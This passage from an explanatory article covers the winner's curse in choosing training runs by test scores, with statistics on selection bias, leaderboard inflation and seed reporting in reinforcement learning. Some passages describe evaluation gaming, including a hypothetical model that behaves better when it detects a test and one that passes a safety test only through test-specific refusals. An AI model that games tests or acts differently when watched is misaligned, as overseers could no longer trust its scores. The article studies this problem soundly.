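# Winner's curse and evaluation gaming when training runs are selected by test scores

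## What choosing a training run by its score involves

Machine-learning developers often train the same model several times, test each result and keep the one that scores best. The winning score tends to overstate the model's quality, because a model can score best partly through luck. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. A model can also score best because it does well only on that test. Evaluation gaming means raising a test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. A developer, an automated search or the model itself can do it, with or without intent.

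Suppose a team wants a language model that refuses to help with dangerous requests. The team trains twenty models with the same data and settings, tests each on 500 harmful prompts, and scores it by the share it handles safely. The scores range from 89% to 95%. The team keeps the 95% model and deletes the rest.

Gaps of that size do occur. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes sets of five models, each set fine-tuned on the same data with the same parameters. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the random seed. Some developers also keep the best run in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations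 and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on a validation set.

### Runs, recipes, seeds and data sets

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. The recipe is the data, code and settings that several runs share. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, likewise counts everything except the random seed as part of the training configuration.

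The seed is the number that starts a program's pseudorandom number generator. The generator typically sets the model's initial weights and may also set the order in which training examples arrive (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*). There is no intuitive reason why one seed should work better than another, so people try several at random.

Language models usually have more than one seed because they go through pretraining on a large body of text and then post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models from 25 pretraining recipes with three pretraining seeds each, and gave every model the same safety training under two post-training seeds, producing 150 models. They also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original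 seed on their own hardware, and compared which jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) worked on each copy. The copies were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than runs from different seeds were. Reusing a seed therefore repeats the program's random choices but does not guarantee the same model.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in a run, so a single run can supply several candidates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, saved one every 100 steps over runs of 1,000 steps. They note that quality can vary drastically even between neighbouring checkpoints when developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers commonly take the checkpoint with the best reward on training or validation data, or the last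 one. A team that tested all ten checkpoints from each of twenty such runs would be choosing among 200 models.

Data sets also have separate uses. A run adjusts the model's weights using examples from the training set. The developer compares candidates on the validation set and measures the chosen one on the test set. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one of the three. The team with twenty models used its 500 prompts to choose among them, so those prompts were a validation set, even if the team calls them a safety test. Nobody has yet measured the chosen model on a test set.

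The selection score is the result a developer uses to choose a run, here 95%. A held-out score is a result on items not used for training or choosing. Inflation is the chosen run's selection score minus its held-out score. If the 95% model handled 92% of 500 new prompts safely, the inflation would be three points. *BRIDGE* (2026), a proposal for blocking false improvements in model updates, explains the cause. A validation score is unbiased for a single model that the developer fixed beforehand, but the score of the best candidate is the highest of many noisy scores.

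### Three ways of choosing

The team in the example decided on twenty runs, trained them all and took the top score. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues call this parallel search in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). The developer trains many runs side by side to get one best output, and no run benefits from the results of another. Because the developer knows the number of candidates, K, the bias is comparatively easy to calculate. Bethard considers picking the best seed on validation data a safe use of seeds, and 12 of the 85 language-processing articles he reviewed did this.

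A developer can instead set a pass mark and stop at the first run that reaches it. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, describes this procedure for a test of alignment, or whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. The developer tests each model once, at the end of training. If the model fails, the developer discards it and starts again with another training idea. If one run in ten passes, the developer needs ten runs on average.

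Each additional training run raises the chance that at least one model passes by luck. If the pass mark is 94% and each model would handle 92% of all prompts of the kind tested safely, any one model has a little over a 5% chance of passing a 500-prompt test. A developer willing to train up to twenty such models has about a two-in-three chance of getting one that passes.

In much development, which follows neither pattern, the developer looks at each result, changes the recipe (adding more examples of refusals, say, or lowering the learning rate) and trains again. Jaderberg and colleagues call this sequential optimisation and give hand tuning as an example. According to the Alignment Forum post, ordinary validation differs from the post's simple procedure because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. The post's argument is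 that validation is still plausibly close to that procedure, because much of it amounts to trying things at random until one scores well.

A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, treats learning from earlier results as an advantage. It argues that a developer with a good test and several attempts should find and drop bad training ideas, which works better than drawing repeatedly from an unchanged list. However, this also leaks information about the test's particular items into the recipe. The score inflation that builds up this way is called adaptive overfitting. It can't be estimated from the number of runs alone, because each new recipe depends on earlier scores.

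Real projects mix these methods. A developer may tune a recipe for months, train eight final runs from it, and then pick a checkpoint from the best run.

### What a selection score contains

The chosen model's 95% has three parts. For any run, write

*s* = *q* + *t* + *e*

where *s* is the selection score and *q* is the property the team wants, namely the share of harmful requests that the model would handle safely in actual use. Now imagine that the team could write an unlimited supply of prompts in the same style as its 500 and score the model on all of them. The result would be *q* + *t*. So *t* is the amount by which this kind of test overstates the model (or understates it, where *t* is negative), and a positive *t* comes from test-specific behaviour: behaviour that raises the score on one test and does not carry over to other situations. The remainder, *e*, is sampling noise, the gap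 between the score on these 500 prompts on this occasion and the score on the unlimited supply.

Some of the noise in a score comes from the choice of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger, unseen pool, so a researcher can calculate how far a score may be from the model's long-run rate. If that rate is 92%, the standard error on 500 independent prompts is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, comes with the warning that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise, even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

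The model's answers vary too, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when the same prompts were repeated at temperature 1.0, which leaves much of that randomness in place, answers flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 19.4%. At temperature zero, the rate was still 7.8%.

Using four times as many prompts halves the noise in a score. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the part of the noise that comes from the model's randomness. A score on 500 fresh prompts is just as noisy as a score on the original 500, but the noise is no longer biased towards the chosen model. Chang and colleagues applied the same idea to sampled answers when they looked for the prompts that made a model fail most often. They picked the prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the model on the other half,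 so that luck in the first half would not affect the measurement.

Neither remedy affects *t*. Suppose one of the twenty models has learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains the stock phrases of published jailbreaks. It will do well on 500 fresh prompts that contain those phrases, and badly on a dangerous request in plain words. Or suppose a model has some evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and behaves better when it detects a test. It will behave just as well on fresh prompts that look as much like a test as the originals, and the team will measure zero inflation.

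A different kind of test exposes *t*. Kramár and colleagues validated their probes only on short prompts, then included very long ones in the final test. The attention probe, an established design, missed 10% of the short attack prompts and 88% of the long ones. Adding more short prompts would not have revealed this. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) applies the same idea to scientific knowledge. A Claude Sonnet model had a headline score of 0.840 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Counting the attempts in which it never reached an answer lowered this to 0.626. On a newer and larger set of questions in the same subjects, it scored 0.547. The paper plausibly attributes this further drop of 7.9 points to the model's earlier exposure to the GPQA questions, but some of it could equally come from a difference in difficulty. This is the weakness of using a different test, since every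 new test has its own *t*. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) takes from educational measurement the general caution that a score shows observed performance and supports a claim about a domain only as far as the tasks represent it.

The share of the spread between runs that is real varies a lot. Jordan trained 60,000 networks from one recipe on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and scored each on two halves of the test set. Average accuracy was 94.42% and the best runs passed 95%, but the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average by only 0.02% on the other, so almost all of the spread was *e*. For the probes at Google DeepMind, choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data cut the test loss (a weighted error rate) by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. That is a modest gain, given that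 the best type of probe scored 0.025 and a simple linear one 0.064. Jordan also found exceptions to his result, including when training is unstable and when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Safety tests often fall under the second exception, because attackers write prompts unlike those a model saw in training, so seeds may matter more there than they did on CIFAR-10.

### How selection differs from gradient training

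Selection can look like a weak form of training, because both push a score upward. They act on different things. In gradient training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, a numerical measure of error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the step size. Training applies many thousands of these steps in sequence to one model. If the developer adds a safety test to *L*, every step changes the weights in whatever way most readily moves the model toward passing the test.

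Selection compares finished models and returns the one with the highest score *s*, without changing its weights. It cannot produce a trait that none of the runs has, but a trait found in only one run out of twenty can become a trait of the released model. Selection also conveys little information. A choice among twenty models carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whereas a single gradient step supplies a separate number for every weight. However, selection can use almost any test. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the measure for comparing models need not be differentiable or match the training objective, so a pass-or-fail verdict or a human judgement will work.

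Population-based training combines gradient training with selection among models. A group of models trains in parallel, and at intervals a model that lags behind copies the weights of a better one and continues training with slightly altered settings. "Population Based Training of Neural Networks" compares this to genetic algorithms. A team that trains twenty models from different random seeds and keeps the one with the best score is running one generation of such a search on top of ordinary training. Each time the team changes the recipe in response to the scores, it adds another generation.

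The same comparison applies when the score comes from a safety test. The central question is whether keeping the runs that pass produces safe models or models that only look safe on the test. The Alignment Forum post is hopeful, arguing that selecting on a test leaves it far more informative than training against it does. The answer depends largely on how the runs differ. If they differ mainly in *q*, selection favours safer models, but if *q* hardly varies and *t* does, it favours models that happen to fit the test.

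## Why the top score overstates the run that earned it

Sampling noise alone is enough to make the top score too high, even if no model has learned to fit the test. The idea comes from auctions for oil leases. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies earned so little on the offshore tracts they had won. Each company bases its bid on an estimate of how much oil a tract holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bid usually comes from a company whose estimate is too high, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding*, in *Operations Research*, later turned this hypothesis into a formal model and found that it holds much more generally. Thaler (1988), who credits the three engineers with introducing the winner's curse, describes a classroom version in which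 a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

The same bias arises without rival bidders. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is, on average, worse than its estimate. A developer choosing among training runs is in this position. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites the engineers' article and treats the winner's curse as a related bias. The name "optimizer's curse" apparently began with this paper, according to a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), whose author published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

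Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. Suppose W is the run with the highest score and B is the run with the highest true value (they may be the same run). W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so W's error (score minus true value) is at least as large as B's. The test results don't affect which run is B, so B's score is right on average. W's score therefore can't be too low on average, and it is too high on average if noise ever puts a run other than B on top.

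### How much of the lead is luck

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose a team trains *K* runs from one recipe, and their true values (*q* + *t* in the earlier notation) are normally distributed with standard deviation *s* (not a selection score here). Assume each test result adds independent normal noise with standard deviation *e*.

Independent variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). Now write *k*(*K*) for the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. Smith and Winkler's values for it are 0.85 for three draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The winner's expected lead over the average run is then

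lead = *k*(*K*) × √(*s*² + *e*²)

Only part of that lead is real. A run with a high score probably had some good luck, so its expected true value lies somewhere between the average and its score. How far along depends on how closely scores track true values. For normal distributions, the fraction is the covariance of score and true value, which is *s*², divided by the variance of the scores. So

real fraction = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

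and the rest of the lead is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result and point out that animal and plant breeders have long used it. A breeder who mates the largest animals gets offspring that keep only the heritable part of their parents' advantage.

Suppose the team trains 20 runs whose true values have a spread of 2 points around an average of 90% safe answers, and tests each run on 200 items. The noise is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points, and *k*(20) is about 1.87. The winner leads the average run by about 5.44 points, of which 2.56 are real and 2.88 are luck. The winner would score about 95.4%, although its true value is about 92.6%.

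| Runs trained | *k*(*K*) | Winner's lead (points) | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.39 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.49 | 2.11 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.44 | 2.56 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.31 | 3.44 | 3.87 |

Going from 20 runs to 100 costs five times as much training and adds less than a point of real quality. The real and lucky parts grow together, because the fraction does not depend on the number of runs. (The normal curve is only an approximation for percentages, and it gets worse as scores approach 100%.)

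With more test items, a larger share of the winner's lead is real. Using 800 items instead of 200 lowers the noise to about 1.1 points, and the winner's lead is 4.23 points, of which 3.30 are real and 0.93 are luck. The team gets a more accurate score and, on average, a better model, because noise decides the winner less often. The real share depends just as much on how much the runs truly differ. If all 20 were equally good, the winner would still lead by almost 4 points on 200 items, all of it luck. Jordan's image classifiers were close to this case, since they differed so little once he tested them on new images.

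The formula still counts any gain from test-specific behaviour as a real part of the lead, because fresh items of the same kind do not expose that behaviour.

Hu and Tang checked the real fraction against data. In their experiments, Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the program tested four rewrites at a time. The researchers scored every rewrite on a large set of questions, picked the best of each four using one part of the set, and measured its lead on the rest. With 16 questions for choosing, the lead on the rest was between 1% and 51% of the original lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and between 8 and 256 questions, the formula's fraction differed from the measured one by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tended to be too high where a few rewrites scored very badly, because these widen the spread of scores without making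 the good rewrites easier to tell apart. The candidates were instructions rather than training runs, but the formula does not depend on where candidates come from.

### Noise that all the runs share

The example treated the noise in the 20 scores as independent, which is right if each run is tested on its own random set of prompts. But developers usually give every run the same prompts. If the 200 prompts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and the order of the runs stays the same. Shared noise therefore doesn't affect which run the team chooses. It can still make the winner's score too high or too low on a particular test, but over many tests these errors cancel out.

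Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears. Their practical example is a set of plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground, so an error in that estimate affects every plan.

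The *e* in the formula should therefore include only the noise that differs between runs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, that noise made up 44% to 60% of the variance in a candidate's measured gain over the instruction it was meant to replace. If half the noise variance in the 20-run example were shared, the winner's lead would shrink to about 4.67 points, of which 2.99 would be real and 1.68 luck. The original figures are closer to a worst case for a team that uses one set of prompts.

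### Passing a fixed mark

A developer who stops at the first run to reach a pass mark has the same problem, even without comparing runs. Suppose the mark is 94% in the 20-run example with independent noise. About one run in twelve reaches it. The runs that pass score 95.3% on average, but their average true value is 92.5%, which is below the mark.

The bias is worse when most candidates fall short. Hu and Tang consider a candidate whose true value is exactly one *e* below the mark. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it passes, its score is too high by 1.53*e* on average. With *e* at 2.1 points, when such a model passes despite deserving to fail, its score is 3.2 points too high on average.

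Safety tests often allow no failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts. The chance that it gets through 300 prompts without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the developer chose the model before testing, 300 clean answers are therefore fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. But if the developer trains and tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or about 63%. The developer can then release a model that passed the test but would still give harmful answers to about 1% of similar prompts. The test would need nearly 600 prompts to bring the chance that any of the 20 models passes back down to 5%.

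The 63% figure depends on the models failing on different prompts. If all 20 have the same weaknesses, they will mostly pass or fail together, and the chance that any of them passes falls towards 5%. But an unusually easy set of prompts can then make all 20 pass, because shared noise cancels out when runs are compared with each other but not when they are measured against a fixed pass mark.

### A biased score can still point to the best choice

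The top score is still a good way to choose a run, though it would be a mistake to promise customers the 95.4% it shows. If every run has the same amount of noise and comes from the same recipe, correcting for luck moves all the scores towards the average by the same fraction. Their order doesn't change, so the run with the highest score also has the highest expected true value. In the 20-run example, a team that picks the winner gets a model 2.56 points better than the average run, while a team that picks at random gains nothing.

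The run with the highest score may not be the best one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated testing two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winning model's true rate averaged only 50.3%. The weaker model won 43% of the time, so picking the higher score was only slightly better than picking at random, though the weaker model was worse by just half a point. When the researchers widened the gap between the models to 10 points, almost all of this overstatement disappeared because the better model nearly always won.

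When options differ moderately in true value, the highest estimate often belongs to the best option and still overstates its value. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart. The decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. They originally reported 0.22, but *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) reports an error in their simulation. The corrected bias also fades more slowly as the options move apart. When they are two standard deviations apart, the decision maker is right 92% of the time, and the average overstatement is still 0.21 standard deviations.

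### When the highest score is the wrong choice

The argument for taking the top score depends on every score being equally noisy. Suppose one run scores 96% on 50 prompts and another scores 94% on 2,000, and both come from the recipe whose runs have true values averaging 90% with a spread of 2 points. On 50 prompts, only about 18% of a run's lead over that average is expected to be real, so the first run's expected true value is 91.1%. On 2,000 prompts, about 90% of the lead is expected to be real, which gives the second run an expected true value of 93.6%, so the team should keep the second run despite its lower score. This can easily happen when developers screen many checkpoints on a short test and put only a few through a long one.

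A similar problem arises when comparing runs from different recipes. If two runs both score 94% on 200 items, but one comes from a recipe that averages 90% and the other from a recipe that averages 86%, the second run needed more luck. With a spread of 2 points within each recipe, their expected true values are 91.9% and 89.8%. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by these expected values instead of raw scores. Ben-Haim points out that this requires someone to supply the averages and spreads.

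When some scores are noisier than others, raising the pass mark can also lower the average quality of the candidates that pass. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the mean get scores with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, and all others get exact scores. With a pass mark of 1.5, the candidates that pass have an average quality of about 0.70. Raising the mark to 3 lowers this to about 0.34, because hardly any candidates are truly that good and nearly all that pass are mediocre ones with lucky scores.

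The shape of the error distribution also matters, even when it is the same for every run. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error beyond a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about keeping only candidates that score above a threshold, where the score is true quality plus an independent error. If the error has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the candidates kept grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is enough heavier than that of quality, their expected quality falls back towards the average of all candidates, so extreme selection achieves nothing. They call this second result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's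 law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from both good quality and good luck, so higher scores still indicate better candidates. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a single extreme error, which is no evidence of quality.

A test score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it can't exceed 100%, but faults in the testing can still produce extreme errors. They are a more plausible source of such errors than sampling, since the noise in an average of a few hundred pass-or-fail items is close to normal. Suppose a test rewards refusals, the connection to the model breaks down in 2% of evaluations, and the scoring program counts every missing answer as a refusal. Among 20 runs, the chance that this happens at least once is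 about one in three, and the affected run will probably have the highest score even though it is no better than an ordinary run. The more runs a team trains, the more likely it is that the top score comes from such a fault.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the output of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, though one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about the tails, but it doesn't establish that selection on such scores is safe. The theorem that links light tails to safe selection also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate that condition.

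### The size of the effect on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues measured the winner's curse on public rankings of language models. They took the task-by-task results of every listed model on 14 benchmarks from five families, covering software repair, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. To estimate the inflation in the top score, they repeatedly resampled a benchmark's tasks, found the top-scoring model on each sample, and compared its score there with its score on the full benchmark.

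The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceed one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier, a group of models that can't be ranked from the test results, contains more than one model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation of top score (points) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
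| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

The top score is inflated most on short tests, as the formula implies. The telecom benchmark, with only 114 tasks, is an exception because one model was clearly ahead, so luck had little effect on which model came first.

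Xu and colleagues also checked their statistical estimates directly. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the leader on one half, and scored it on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the gap between the leader's two scores averaged 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. Subtracting the estimated inflation reduced the average gap to 0.73 points, which suggests that the estimates are about the right size, although they were too large on some benchmarks and too small on others. The inflation should be around 30% smaller on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks.

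On the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, two systems shared the top score of 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.90 points. If all 173 systems had been equally good, with independent noise, the formula would put the inflation at nearly five points. The estimate is much lower because most of the systems were clearly weaker than the leaders, and because systems tend to fail on the same problems. Even so, seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.90 points, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

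That comparison applies the 2026 leaders' inflation to records set earlier, when fewer systems were competing, so it is only a rough guide to any single record. A new leader is probably better than the one it replaced, even when its margin is too small to prove it, so the comparison doesn't mean that seven of the records were false. The estimates cover only the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains. They leave out the randomness in a model's answers and any inflation from repeated submissions or training data that included the tasks.

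## Reporting the best seeds in deep reinforcement learning

A leaderboard ranks finished models, but researchers who invent a training algorithm usually want to know how well it works in general, and they can observe only a few runs. This became a serious problem during the 2010s in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network, the agent, learns by trying actions in an environment such as a video game and receiving rewards. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. Some papers reported only their best few runs.

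Reinforcement learning runs diverge because each agent produces its own training data. An image classifier sees the same pictures whatever its seed, but an agent learns only from the situations its own actions lead to. An agent that happens on a good move early earns rewards for it, repeats it and meets the situations that follow, while another with the same settings may never get that far. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, point out that poor starting weights or unlucky early actions can leave an agent stuck with a mediocre strategy. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, describe one such strategy in Swimmer, a simulated body in a water-like fluid, where an agent can earn a return (total reward) of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim.

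### Top runs and small averages

Henderson and colleagues listed how many runs each of seven papers based its results on. One reported its top five runs and another its top two or top three. The other five papers used between three and nine runs. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) noticed that several well-known code libraries included a routine for finding the best random seed. They also complained that many papers gave only the maximum average return. In their runs of one algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average return after 500 iterations was 2,021 and the maximum average return was 3,229.

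Averaging the top few runs reduces the winner's curse but does not remove it. If a team trains ten runs with normally distributed scores and averages the best two, the result will on average be about 1.27 standard deviations above the algorithm's true average. A rival algorithm's score has no such upward bias if its inventors averaged all ten of their runs.

Researchers used few runs partly because each run took a lot of computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

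### Ten identical runs, two different averages

Islam and colleagues tested how much seeds alone could distort a comparison. They tuned Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and ran it ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Henderson and colleagues reported the same result. A researcher who had labelled one group "our method" and the other "baseline" could have published a false claim of improvement.

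On Hopper, the same exercise gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). The HalfCheetah result shows only that such a gap can occur, not how often it does. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the papers show one. The test figures are averages over all of training, and successive points on a learning curve depend on each other, so the p-value of 0.0016 is not a reliable estimate of the odds of such a gap.

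Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often false differences appear. They recommend Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*N* + *s*₂²/*N*)

Here *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two algorithms' average scores over *N* seeds each, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations between seeds. Their opening example compares two sets of five seeds, both run with the same code for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), another common algorithm. The two sets differed significantly on HalfCheetah (p = 0.031).

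They then took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should find a difference in 5% of the draws. With five seeds per group, Welch's test found one in somewhat more than 5%, and a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, found one in about 10%. A properly tested comparison of five runs with five others, with no runs left out, is therefore more reliable than the HalfCheetah split suggests.

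Missing a real improvement was a much bigger risk. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds each, and Welch's test found no significant difference. If the true gap were as large as the observed one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds per variant and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds each, the test found a significant difference.

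A researcher can use this calculation to plan the number of seeds, but it requires a good estimate of the standard deviation across seeds, and estimates from a few runs tend to be too low. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher who underestimates the standard deviation by 40% would plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They advise using at least 20 seeds in the pilot study.

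Running more seeds helps only if the paper reports all of them. A t-test requires the reported runs to be a fair sample of what the algorithm produces, and the top three of ten runs are not.

### Intervals and the interquartile mean

By 2021 the field had a standard test of fast learning, Atari 100k, in which an agent learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then sampled smaller sets of those runs to see what results a typical study would have produced.

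Papers usually summarised the 26 games by the median score, which varied a lot from one set of runs to another. Even two identical experiments with 100 runs each could have medians that differed by 20%. Researchers would have needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

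Reporting best scores caused larger distortions. Some papers gave the highest score an agent reached at any point in training, or the highest across runs, while others gave the score at the end of training. The published results for an algorithm called CURL were best scores, and they appeared to beat those of an older algorithm called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published results. Their data strongly favoured DER when both algorithms were scored the same way.

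Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. They compute it with a bootstrap, in which a program randomly draws runs for each game, with replacement, until it has as many as the researchers trained, and then recalculates the overall score. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Colas and colleagues warned against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 seeds, but they were resampling a handful of scores from one task, whereas three runs on 26 games supply 78 scores. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow.

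Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarize results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 6.0. The mean is 1.0, mostly because of the one game that scored 6.0. The median is 0.25 and would not change if the 0.1 fell to 0. The interquartile mean is 0.275, and it uses four scores instead of two, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next. This makes it suitable for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor guide to bad runs because it ignores the worst quarter of the scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the whole distribution.

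### One trained agent can vary too

The studies so far looked at differences between runs, while Clary and colleagues looked at single trained agents, whose weights no longer change. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every agent play its game 100 times.

On Breakout, agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. A standard error can be small even when scores vary widely, because it shrinks as the number of games grows. If this one was calculated from all 1,000 games played by the ten agents, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 100. On Q\*bert, agents trained with one of the algorithms tended to score either well above or well below their mean of 2,425, and scores near the mean were among the rarest.

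A researcher who chooses between agents by their highest score therefore tends to choose an erratic agent rather than a good one. Choosing by the mean of a few games has the same problem to a lesser degree. Clary and colleagues suggest having the chosen agent play again and reporting the new scores, which takes far less compute than training more agents.

### The typical run and the policy worth keeping

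Much of the argument over seeds comes from confusing claims about algorithms with claims about policies. A claim that an algorithm reaches 5,000 on HalfCheetah is about what other people should expect when they run it, and the best of ten seeds is weak evidence of that. The same score can still be true of the policy from the best seed, which is a single set of weights, even if the other nine runs failed.

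Keeping the best policy is legitimate if people will use that policy and someone tests it again after choosing it. A company that trains ten controllers for a robot and installs one has no reason to pick an average one, but it should retest the one it picks, because a score selected for being the highest is biased upward. If the company later retrains for a new robot, the old controller's score is of little use for predicting the result, since the new run will be subject to new random variation.

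Henderson and colleagues advise averaging over seeds unless seed selection is "explicitly part of the algorithm". An algorithm that trains ten seeds and keeps the best uses ten runs, so the methods it is compared with should also get ten runs.

Comparing algorithms by their best runs instead of their average runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose algorithm A's runs have true values averaging 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and algorithm B's average 68 with a standard deviation of 6. A is the better choice for someone who can train only one run. But the best of ten runs is expected to reach about 77 with B and 73 with A, so B is better for someone who can train ten and identify the best. Even with two runs each, B's best is expected to be slightly higher.

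### Reporting the expected maximum

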